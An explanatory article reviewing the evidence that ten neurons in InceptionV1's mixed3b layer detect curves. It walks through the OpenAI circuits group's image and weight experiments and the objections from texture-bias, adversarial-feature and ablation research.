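# Are InceptionV1's curve detectors really curve detectors? The evidence and its critics

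## The ten neurons and the dispute over them before 2020

A curve detector is a neuron in an artificial neural network that gives a high output when a curved line or edge appears in a particular part of an image. In 2020, OpenAI researchers including Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah argued that ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 are curve detectors, each responding to curves that face a different direction. They meant the ten as a test case for the larger question of whether the individual parts of a neural network respond to anything a person could name.

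It is difficult to show that a neuron detects curves and not something that merely accompanies them. Clocks, wheels and the rims of cups have curved edges, but they also tend to have tick marks, spokes and shiny surfaces. A neuron that responds to shine would fire on many of the same photographs as a neuron that responds to curves.

### From pixels to mixed3b

InceptionV1 takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. Its makers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by adjusting its numerical weights in small steps to raise the probabilities of the correct labels. The training did not specifically target curve detection. If any of the network's neurons do detect curves, it is presumably because this helped later layers tell the categories apart.

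In a convolutional network like this one, a neuron is a single pattern of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. To get the neuron's value at one position, the network multiplies the outputs of nearby neurons in the previous layer by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The network then sets negative values to zero, an operation with the name ReLU (rectified linear unit), so that

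output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

where the a's are outputs from the layer before, the w's are weights and b is the bias. A neuron "fires" wherever this output is above zero. Weights can be negative, in which case activity in the earlier neuron holds the later one down. The region of the original image that can influence the value at one position is the neuron's receptive field. It widens from layer to layer, since each neuron gathers from a neighborhood of neurons that have gathered from neighborhoods of their own.

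The ten neurons are in the layer mixed3b, or 3b for short, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 of that layer. Mixed3b is the fifth of the network's early layers. The first layer consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are striped patterns of weights that respond to an edge at one angle. The edge neurons in the second layer tolerate some shift in the edge's position. The third layer has line detectors and tiny curve detectors, and the fourth, mixed3a, has larger but still rudimentary curve detectors. Mixed3b is therefore a few layers above the edge detectors, which the field accepts, and well below the neurons that supposedly respond to dog heads or cars. The five early layers hold 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons.

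### What the OpenAI group described

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) describes the curve detectors in mixed3b as neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. InceptionV1 takes images 224 pixels wide, so a full circle with that radius would span a little over half the image's width. Each neuron responds to curves in its own orientation, which can be anywhere in the full 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different when rotated by 180 degrees. The neurons also fire slightly more when short lines stand perpendicular to the curve and when its two sides differ in color, though neither trait is part of the ordinary idea of a curve.

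Olah and colleagues do not count as curve detectors the many neurons in InceptionV1 that use curves to detect something else, such as a circle, a spiral, an S-shape, an hourglass or a rounded solid. They also exclude neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners. These exclusions make the claim precise enough to test. They also mean that people picked the ten neurons by inspection, so the behavior of the ten is weak evidence of how the average neuron in mixed3b behaves.

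### The dispute

Olah and colleagues wrote that the field was divided over whether neurons like these exist at all, and that the division was hard to pin down because people rarely wrote out their full positions. Many researchers treated the existence of meaningful neurons as almost trivial. The textbook account assumed them. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, for example, wrote in 2015 that middle layers recognize parts of familiar objects and later layers combine the parts. Other researchers thought that the supposed eye detectors and car detectors were mistakes. Olah and colleagues added that people on both sides lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that happens to go with the object.

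Texture was the skeptics' best-known theme. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a classifier that examines an image in small square patches and ignores their arrangement. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. Across such a patch, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by only about two pixels. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without any neuron whose input spans a curve of the size at issue.

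*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ordinary networks classify objects by shape or by texture. It used 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people gave one of the two matching answers, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, classified by shape in 31.2% of such cases and by texture in the rest.

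This result counts against the view that the network recognizes objects mainly by assembling shapes. It is much weaker evidence against curve neurons, because Geirhos and colleagues recorded only the final label. A neuron in the fifth layer may respond to curves even if later layers give most of their weight to textures such as fur. The preference for texture also depends on training. When the same team trained another standard network, ResNet-50, on images with scrambled textures, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

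The texture finding has also been disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, degraded one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, so they inferred that it relies on local shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the hybrid images were hard to recognize. When networks could choose from all ImageNet labels, they correctly named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that smoothing and shuffling do unequal damage. They compared blurred and warped images that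 they estimated had lost similar amounts of category information. All five convolutional networks they tested were impaired more by the blur, which suggests a reliance on texture. The question remains open, and none of these experiments measured what an individual neuron responds to.

A second doubt, closer to the curve claim, is that networks may rely on patterns people cannot perceive. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered the frequencies in images to change their fine statistics but not their content, and found performance gaps of up to 28% between the resulting test sets. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied images with alterations, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a network give the wrong label. They traced the errors to "non-robust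 features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but break under tiny changes and mean nothing to a human viewer. In one experiment, they deliberately gave such altered images the wrong labels and trained a new network on them. The network still learned to classify ordinary photographs.

If real curves come with a faint pixel pattern of this sort, a neuron could respond to the pattern instead of the curve and still look like a curve detector on every photograph. Later work narrows this concern but doesn't remove it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features rest on the same underlying patterns as the recognizable ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images exploit only blind spots in one particular set of weights, not any feature of the data.

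Other skeptics granted that selective neurons exist and doubted that they matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off neurons one at a time (ablation) and compared the damage with each neuron's class selectivity,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activity on its favorite category and μ_rest its mean activity on all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that treats all categories alike and 1 for a neuron that fires for one category only. In an ImageNet network the loss of a highly selective neuron did no more harm than the loss of an unselective one. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, the more selective neurons mattered less, with a rank correlation of −0.43. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built on highly selective neurons,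 or on finding the best input for a single neuron, "may be misleading".

They added that they had measured selectivity for categories, not features. This caveat matters a great deal for curves, because clocks, cups and wheels all contain them, so a perfect curve detector could score low on the index. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one neuron barely changes average accuracy but tends to reduce accuracy significantly on a few categories. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing neurons with strong orientation selectivity, the property at issue in mixed3b, hurt accuracy more than removing neurons with little. Leavitt and Morcos are cautious about all these ablation results, because other neurons may do the same job as the missing one and because ablation cannot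 show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters for learning mainly in the first rounds of training.

The skeptics' one undisputed piece of evidence was that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues' example is 4e:55, a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite the neuron show whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so it is not responding to a hidden resemblance among them. Anyone who had looked only at its cat photographs would have called it a cat detector. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings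 each represents 25 possible relations at once.

### Why curves

The OpenAI group chose curves with this dispute in mind. A curve detector is only slightly more complex than an edge detector, so a skeptic can take the claim seriously without assuming much. A short program can draw curves of any orientation and radius, while dog heads are much harder to generate. Few layers separate mixed3b from the pixels, so a researcher can trace every chain of connections back to the input. Detecting curves is still a real task, since classical computer vision has long struggled to find them in natural photographs.

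The drawback of this choice is that someone who doubts that networks contain face detectors could accept all ten curve detectors and concede very little. The group hoped for either agreement on this one case or a clearer statement of where the disagreement lay.

### Four claims in one

It is fairly easy to show that when one of the ten neurons fires strongly, the image contains a curve. In a longer article later in 2020, the group distinguished four further claims that people tend to conflate.

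*Causality* means that the neuron responds to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to appear with them. A bare arc on an empty background, without shine or tick marks, should make it fire. The claim would be doubtful if the arc left the neuron's activation at zero, or if an image optimized to excite the neuron showed only tick marks.

A neuron could pass that test and still respond to only one kind of curve. *Generality* requires that it respond to many kinds, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of color, brightness and texture. A neuron would fail this test if it fired for a black arc on white but not for a white arc on black, or if it stopped firing when the radius shrank by a third.

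*Purity* is the claim that the neuron is not polysemantic, meaning that nothing unrelated drives it. If a second kind of image, without curves, reliably made it fire, that would be evidence against purity, just as the car fronts are evidence against calling 4e:55 a cat detector. Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish because it requires showing that no unrelated trigger exists, and Olah and colleagues concede that their arguments cannot fully exclude a rare one. They also allow for weak responses to edges and angles, which they consider natural by-products of the way the network computes curves. This allowance is reasonable if the weights support that explanation, but without such support it could excuse almost any counterexample.

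The last claim, *family*, is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. If they were evenly spaced, their preferred orientations would be 36 degrees apart, so each neuron would also have to respond to curves somewhat to either side of its preferred orientation. The claim as stated would be false if a clear curve at some orientation excited none of the ten.

Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four use images: feature visualization (images optimized to excite a neuron), dataset examples (real photographs sorted by the response they cause), synthetic examples (curves drawn by a program), and joint tuning (tracking all the neurons as a photograph rotates). The other three use weights and concern how earlier neurons produce the response, how later neurons use it, and whether a network with weights set by hand can reproduce it. Cammarata, Goh and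 colleagues built such a network in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

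## Testing the neurons with images, 2020

Olah (2020) remarked in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that machine learning has no tradition of evaluating claims like these, so it is unsurprising that people disagreed about them. Neuroscience has such a tradition. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), for example, studied cells in V4, a middle stage of visual processing in the brain, by recording their responses to a large set of drawn shapes that systematically combined convex and concave pieces of outline. They had earlier found V4 cells tuned to individual curves and angles. The OpenAI group took its drawn stimuli and tuning curves from this tradition. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus varies.

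The group's longer 2020 article, with Cammarata as first author, applies these methods alongside others that are only possible in an artificial network. The researchers argue that if every method gives the same picture of a neuron, they are unlikely to have missed anything big. That reasoning is strongest when the methods can fail independently, but some of them share parts.

### Optimized images

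Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

new image = old image + step size × (∂ activation / ∂ image)

This basic form of the method doesn't work. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that it produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron and seem closely related to adversarial examples. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalizing fine detail, or randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up.

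For the curve neurons, every optimization run produced an image of a curve. Olah and colleagues take this as evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, because the procedure adds things to the image only to make the neuron fire more. In a photograph of a clock, by contrast, the curved rim might be present without being what makes the neuron fire.

This is a good argument that curves excite the neurons, but it does little to show that subtler patterns don't, since the constraints suppress the patterns that worried the skeptics. If a neuron responded both to arcs and to some faint pixel pattern, a penalty on fine detail would leave the arc and remove the pattern. The optimized images also include color contrast and perpendicular lines, which increase the neurons' activation, so they cannot show how a neuron would respond to an arc alone.

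The group also used feature visualization to test purity. A single optimized image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron, so the researchers optimized several images together and rewarded them for being different. In the version that *Feature Visualization* describes, the program first computes a table G for each image, which records how strongly each pair of neurons in a layer fires at the same places:

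Gᵢⱼ = Σ (output of neuron i at a position × output of neuron j at that position), summed over all positions

It then adds a diversity term to the quantity it maximizes:

diversity = −Σ cosine similarity(G of one image, G of another), summed over all pairs of images

The diversity term is highest when the images excite different combinations of neurons. It can reveal that a neuron has been mislabeled. An ordinary optimized image for 4a:143, a neuron one layer after mixed3b, has eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar in color and texture to dog fur. The term also reveals the unrelated triggers of the polysemantic neuron 4e:55.

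In this test, the curve neurons' images still showed curves, so it is unlikely that any of these neurons has a second trigger about as strong as curves. A weaker one could go unnoticed, because the method searches for images that excite the neuron as much as possible. The diversity term is also crude, because pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant objects to them, such as eyes.

### Photographs at every level of activation

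The group used ImageNet to study what a neuron does at ordinary levels of activation. It focused on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work had to be done by hand, and expected the main ideas to hold for the other nine.

The mean pre-activation of 3b:379 is about −200, and the neuron fires in only 11% of cases. Above zero, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so they become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in strength. A strong activation is many orders of magnitude rarer than a weak one.

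The researchers then randomly sampled photographs from different parts of this range. Those with the strongest activations contained curves like the one in the optimized image. Those with weakly positive activations contained imperfect curves, which were too flat, somewhat off the preferred orientation or flawed in some other way. Activations near zero came from straight lines, images without arcs and some curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

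The negative activations are the most telling evidence, because if a neuron responded to shine or to the texture of clock faces, we wouldn't expect its lowest values to come from curves that face the wrong way. People who look only at the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly never see this, and they can also miss a second kind of image that activates it more weakly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) took the same precaution, sampling photographs from ten evenly spaced intervals of activation.

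### Clocks and attribution

Sorting photographs cannot show what in an image causes the neuron to fire, because the neuron gives a single number for everything in its receptive field. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so from the activations alone, it could be a clock detector.

Attribution breaks the number down into the terms of the weighted sum behind it. Each mixed3a neuron's contribution at each position is its output times its weight:

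attribution = w × a

In a hypothetical example, an early curve detector with an output of 30 and a weight of 2 contributes +60, and a line detector with an output of 20 and a weight of −1 contributes −20. The group took the absolute values, here 60 and 20, to include inhibiting neurons as well as exciting ones. It then used feature visualization to make an image that excites the mixed3a neurons in those proportions. The result is a grayscale drawing of whatever in the photograph raised or lowered 3b:379's activation.

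If the neuron were responding to a clock's numerals or hands, the largest products would belong to earlier neurons that respond to numerals or hands, and those would dominate the drawing. The group found that the curves in the photographs caused the response. This is better evidence of cause than the photographs alone, because it follows the computation inside the network instead of relying on which features tend to appear together.

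The method still has weaknesses. The drawings depend on feature visualization, so they miss the fine patterns that it misses. Taking absolute values also hides whether a line in the drawing excited or inhibited the neuron. The sum is not quite exact because, as Olah and colleagues note, the curve detectors receive their input through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, which the multiplied-out weights ignore.

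### Eight hundred photographs sorted by hand

Cammarata next labeled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. The group had divided the activation scale of 3b:379 into bins 100 units wide and drawn the same number of images at random from each, so that rare strong responses were well represented. There were four labels:

- *Curve*: a curve close to the neuron's preferred orientation that crosses most of the image's width.
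- *Imperfect curve*: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
- *Unrelated*: no curve.
- *Opposing curve*: a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

The labels separated cleanly along the activation scale. This guards against a researcher seeing curves wherever the neuron has fired, but the labels still reflect the judgment of one person, an author of the article, about one neuron.

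Many images that made the neuron fire received neither of the first two labels. The group ran attribution on these images and found that many contained subtle curves. Cammarata had found these hard to judge because hours of looking at curves had produced afterimages that were difficult to tell from faint real curves. The group concluded that in such cases 3b:379 is "a superhuman curve detector". That may be right, but the labels were supposed to be a check independent of the network, and the group overruled them using a method based on the network's own activations. A second labeler who had not spent hours looking at curves would have been a more independent check.

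The equal bins show what the neuron responds to at each level but not how common each level is. When the group weighted the labels by how often each level occurs in ImageNet, the strong responses became too rare to see on the graph. The neuron doesn't fire most of the time, and when it does, it usually fires weakly, at levels where the labels are mixed. It also seemed to fire weakly or not at all for most of the images labeled as curves.

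The group attributed this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100,000 images 89,000 leave the neuron silent and 100 make it fire strongly. If the labeler wrongly sees a curve in just 1% of the silent images, there will be 890 false curves and at most 100 true ones among the strong responses. The neuron would seem to miss most curves even if it had missed none. For this reason the group gave no precision-recall curve, the usual graph for judging a detector. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases detected. The recall figure would mostly have reflected the labeler's mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves open how many real curves the neuron misses.

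Instead, the group weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. A neuron's expected value is its average output,

E[a] = Σ a × p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of activation a, and each level contributes a × p(a) to the total. The reason for using this measure is that later layers multiply the neuron's output by their weights, so an activation of 600 moves them twelve times as much as an activation of 50. The table works through an example with invented numbers for 1,000 images, of which 890 leave the neuron silent.

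| Activation (illustrative) | Images | Labeled curve or imperfect curve | Total activation | Part from curves and imperfect curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 24 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 25 | 15 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 600 | 5 | 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All firing images | 110 | 44 | 12,000 | 7,200 |

In this example, curves of both kinds make up 40% of the images that make the neuron fire (44 of 110) but 60% of the activation (7,200 of 12,000). In the real data for 3b:379, they made up 55% of the expected value. The group called this measure conservative because large activations can have disproportionately large effects. For example, max pooling passes on only the largest value in a neighborhood.

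The figure supports purity less strongly than it may seem to, because about 45% of the neuron's average output came from images that the labeler had put in neither curve category. The group blamed this share on labeling errors and on noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Its evidence for the labeling errors again came from attribution.

The 55% also depends on how generously one defines an imperfect curve, since labeling more images can only raise a share of this kind. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested various scores by corrupting the labels and checking whether the score fell, as it should. When extra labels were added, a score based only on how much of a neuron's firing the label covers never fell in two layers of a scene-recognition network. The correlation between labels and activations fell in more than 99% of cases, whether labels were added or removed. It would therefore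 have been useful to report a correlation alongside the 55%, though the labeling errors would have affected it too.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the group rotated photographs that excited one of them and recorded how the whole family responded. Each neuron's response formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next began. Rotating a photograph does not change its colors, materials or objects, so a neuron that detected shine, or clocks in general, would not have shown this pattern. But the experiment cannot show whether a neuron responds to a curve or to something that always rotates with it, such as the numerals inside the rim of a clock.

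The group wrote a program to draw arcs of varying orientation and radius on plain backgrounds, without the numerals, spokes or shiny surfaces that can accompany curves in photographs. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and they resembled the neuron's optimized image in orientation and curvature. Of the image experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate. Gorton later repeated it on the same neurons, after correcting small errors in a software copy of InceptionV1 that had significantly changed the network's behavior. The neurons again responded to curves near their preferred orientations.

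The drawings also supplied the main evidence that the neurons respond to many kinds of curves. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and changing the curve's color or filling in the shape made little difference. The small effect of color is compatible with their stronger response to curves with different colors on the two sides, because that response depends on contrast and not on any particular color. On a chart of orientation against radius, the responses formed a triangle, with tighter curves exciting a neuron over a wider range of orientations. This is because a nearly straight arc faces only one way, while a full circle contains curves of every orientation.

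A straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, and the neurons responded partially to edges in a narrow band of orientations. This suggested that they might detect any shape with the right orientation. The group could not test every shape, so it chose angles as a test case. An angle excited a neuron when one of its arms lined up with the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The group then drew shapes that changed step by step from angles into arcs, and the peak response rose with each step.

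This result is expected if edges and angles excite the neurons because they resemble curves. If the neurons were polysemantic and responded to angles separately, their response should not keep growing as the corner disappeared. But the experiment covers only shapes that the researchers thought to draw, so it cannot rule out a trigger that nobody suspected.

Drawn shapes can mislead in another way. In the drawing tests, 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The group preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but conceded that such judgments are partly subjective. The mixed3b neurons had neither these extra responses nor the weak "echoes" (responses to curves facing the opposite way) that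 the group found in the curve detectors of the two previous layers.

### Fragility, combing and gaps

Some results fit the group's account less well. On the charts of orientation and radius, wisps of high and low activation ran through the triangles. Barely visible changes to a drawing moved the response by several standard deviations. The group called the neurons fragile and reported the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. It had varied only two properties of a simple drawing, and expected the neurons to be much more fragile if individual pixels could be changed freely.

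A neuron that tolerates a wide range of radii can still react sharply to a tiny change of radius within that range, which qualifies the generality claim. The skeptics' concern about imperceptible patterns therefore applies to these neurons to some degree. Curves activate them, but fine details of how a curve falls on the pixels change the response by amounts that a person could not predict from their idea of a curve.

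A second oddity is that short perpendicular lines on either side of a curve also excite the neurons, an effect the group named combing. It appears in the curve detectors of many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and in line detectors too. There is weak evidence of something similar in animals. When another team used a process like feature visualization on a V4 neuron in a macaque, one of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. When the OpenAI group used the curve detectors to trace curves in photographs, unwanted perpendicular lines appeared along the traced edges.

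The group offered several explanations and did not favor any of them. The neurons may have learned that curves in real objects, such as wheels and clocks, often have perpendicular lines along them. Combing might help the network detect fur, or the perpendicular lines might make a curve stand out from its surroundings. Combing could also be a side effect of how the network builds its detectors. A curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of parallel lines, and some excitation from perpendicular lines may be an easy way to do that.

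If the first explanation of combing is right, the neurons have learned a little of the correlation that the causality tests were meant to exclude, and "curve detector" is a slightly idealized name. If the last is right, combing is an accident of how the neurons are built. Either way, the effect is small compared with the response to the curve itself.

Gaps in the orientations that the neurons cover are a more serious problem, at least for the claim that they form a family. The group summarized the drawn-curve results in a radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which direction from the center shows the curve's orientation and distance shows the strength of the response. The plot for mixed3b had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The group pointed out that the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help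 to fill the gaps. But these are not among the ten, and a neuron with two preferred orientations may itself be polysemantic. Gorton found additional curve features in the gaps by looking at combinations of neurons, and describes several of them as orientations to which no curve neuron responds. So the ten neurons do not cover the full circle by themselves, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats each of them as a narrow wedge of a single continuous structure that does.

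## Reading and rebuilding the weights, 2020 to 2021

The weights determine a neuron's response to every possible image, so a researcher who fully understood them could rule out an unrelated trigger without searching for one. Olah and colleagues understood enough of the weights, though not all, to write their own curve detector.

### From edges to curves

The network builds its curve detectors over five layers. Later neurons combine the first layer's Gabor filters into proto-lines, which are rough detectors of short lines. The proto-lines are then combined into line detectors and early curve detectors, which provide most of the input to the ten curve detectors in mixed3b.

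At each stage, a neuron that detects a larger shape has positive weights from neurons that detect the smaller shapes along its outline. An arch, for example, is roughly a rising line on the left, a level line at the top and a falling line on the right, so a neuron with positive weights from the matching line detectors in those places will respond to arches.

Color enters the circuit by a separate route. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a change between any two colors across a line excites the line detectors, while a change of color along the line inhibits them. This probably contributes to the curve neurons' preference for color contrast.

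### Reading one grid of weights

The network computes a curve detector's value at one position from a five-by-five patch of positions in mixed3a. Each mixed3a neuron therefore has 25 weights to the curve detector, one for each position in the patch. The table shows invented weights from an early arch detector to a mixed3b arch detector. They follow the pattern Olah and colleagues describe, with positive weights in the shape of the curve and zero or small negative weights around it.

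| | Far left | Left | Middle | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an arch in the image makes the early detector output 10 at each of the five positions with positive weights. The contribution to the curve detector is 10 × (2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 110. If the arch is one row lower, the same outputs are multiplied by different weights and contribute −10. The network still detects the lower arch, because it applies the same grid at every position and gets the high value one row down.

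Early detectors of curves that face the opposite way have negative weights all along the arch. If those weights were −2 at the same five positions, an output of 10 at each would contribute −100 in total. The negative weights fit two results from the image experiments. The photographs that gave 3b:379 its lowest values showed curves facing the opposite way, and the mixed3b neurons lack the echoes of the earlier curve detectors. An early arch detector that responds weakly to an upside-down arch passes on some excitation, but the early detector for upside-down arches responds more strongly, and its negative weights cancel that excitation.

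When an early detector's orientation is close but not identical to the curve detector's, its positive weights are often larger on one side of the curve. This makes sense because the two halves of an arch tilt in different directions, so an early detector can match one half better than the other.

### Ten rotations of one pattern

The grids for the other nine neurons show much the same pattern at other angles. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, a term from mathematics. If x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' activations at a point, and g is a rotation by 36 degrees, then

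f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Rotating the image around the point and then reading the activations (left) gives the same result as reading the activations first and then shifting each by one place along the list (right), if the ten neurons are exact, evenly spaced copies of one another. In InceptionV1, the two results agree only approximately.

Equivariance makes the circuit much easier to understand. Two families of ten neurons have 100 grids of weights between them, but if the weights depend only on the difference in orientation between two neurons, there are ten patterns to learn, each in ten rotations. The whole curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters (weights and biases). By one estimate, symmetry reduces what a person has to understand about 50-fold, to the equivalent of about 1,000 numbers.

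The published examples are tidier than the circuit as a whole. To show the pattern, Olah and colleagues picked four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, and they acknowledge choosing them for their clean weights and even spacing. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* helps readers check for selective examples. They can click on any neuron and see its weights to the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the layer before and the layer after, but not its weaker connections.

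The group also tested whether a different kind of network would learn similar neurons. It trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The model's accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b contained curve detectors. The design guaranteed the rotated copies but not that the copied pattern would be a curve, so the result is modest evidence that curve detectors are useful for classifying photographs and not a quirk of one training run.

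### What the next layer does with curves

Neurons in the next layer, mixed4a, combine the curve detectors to detect more complex shapes, including circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. A large-circle detector combines curve detectors of different orientations. Its weights rotate with the orientation of the curve, so each curve excites it at the position where that curve would lie on the circle. A small-circle detector in mixed3a combines smaller curve detectors in the same way.

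This arrangement is good evidence of what the ten neurons signal, because no researcher designed it. If the neurons responded to shine, there would be no reason for training to place them around a ring in order of orientation. But the arrangement shows only which connections are strong, not how much the circle detector or the network's final answer depends on the ten neurons.

### What the grids leave out

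Besides its strong connections, each curve detector has a long tail of small weights that Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) did not understand. In *Visualizing Weights*, they explain that they generally looked at the largest weights because it was impractical to look at all of them. They did not know how much of the explanation lay in the small weights, but the existence of polysemantic neurons made them suspect that it could be an important part.

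Small weights can have a large combined effect, as a rough calculation shows. Mixed3a has 256 neurons, so one curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 incoming weights. Suppose that 100 of them are 2 and the other 6,300 have a size of 0.05. If every earlier neuron outputs 1, the large weights add 200. The small ones add only about 4 if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel, but they add 315 if they are all positive. They may well mostly cancel on ordinary images. But an image that happened to activate the neurons with small positive weights and not those with small negative ones could drive the curve detector without containing a curve, and the grids would not show this. The argument from weights therefore supports purity less firmly than it supports causality.

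The grids are also approximate. A 1×1 convolution mixes the neurons at each position into a smaller set of channels before the 5×5 convolution. The group multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a single grid for each pair of neurons, which, like the attributions, ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions.

Multiplied-out weights can mislead, and Voss and colleagues give an example from the same layer. The neuron 3b:345 detects object boundaries, partly from places where fine texture meets smooth background. It takes input from detectors of fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine changes. Suppose an earlier texture neuron contributes +3 to one of these detectors and −3 to the other. When the weights are multiplied out, the two paths cancel to 0, as if the texture neuron had no influence. In the network, the ReLU turns −3 into 0, so the +3 gets through. A similar cancellation could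 hide an input to the curve detectors.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises a more general objection to circuits that people read by hand. Using a car detector as its example, it asks what justifies the choice of connections and how much of the neuron's original activity the simplified circuit preserves. It proposes removing connections automatically and measuring how well the activity is preserved at each stage. Olah and colleagues wrote that early curves and lines seem to be "the primary story" of the curve detectors. A similar measurement would show how much of the curve detectors' activity is preserved when only the connections from those features are kept.

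### A curve detector written by hand

The OpenAI group's best answer to these doubts was to rebuild the circuit from its own description. Before *Curve Circuits* appeared, Olah had presented the result in a 2020 talk as a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers. A small Python program set the weights according to the rules above, without copying the originals or using any training. Cammarata and colleagues then tested the artificial and real neurons on drawn curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

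A network built from the strong connections alone would have responded poorly if those connections had accounted for only a vague preference for curves and the long tail of weaker ones had produced the rest of the tuning. The network worked, which shows that the algorithm the group described is sufficient to produce curve detectors with similar tuning. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls the ability to write weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

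The experiment doesn't quite fit the term "clean room", which in software engineering means that programmers rewrite a program from a description of its behavior without having seen the code. Olah built the artificial network and was also the first to work out how lines and edges form the curve neurons, so he had studied the originals closely. This matters little for the question of sufficiency, because the artificial neurons work regardless of where the idea came from. But it means the experiment is not an independent confirmation by someone who knew only the written account.

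The artificial detectors were also not robust to color and texture, unlike the real ones, so the real circuit must contain something that the handwritten one lacks. Part of it may be the color-contrast input to the line detectors. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata had also found that the shape neurons take input from increasingly sophisticated texture neurons from layer to layer. The handwritten network therefore reproduces the real neurons' response to clean drawings better than the generality that the group claimed for them.

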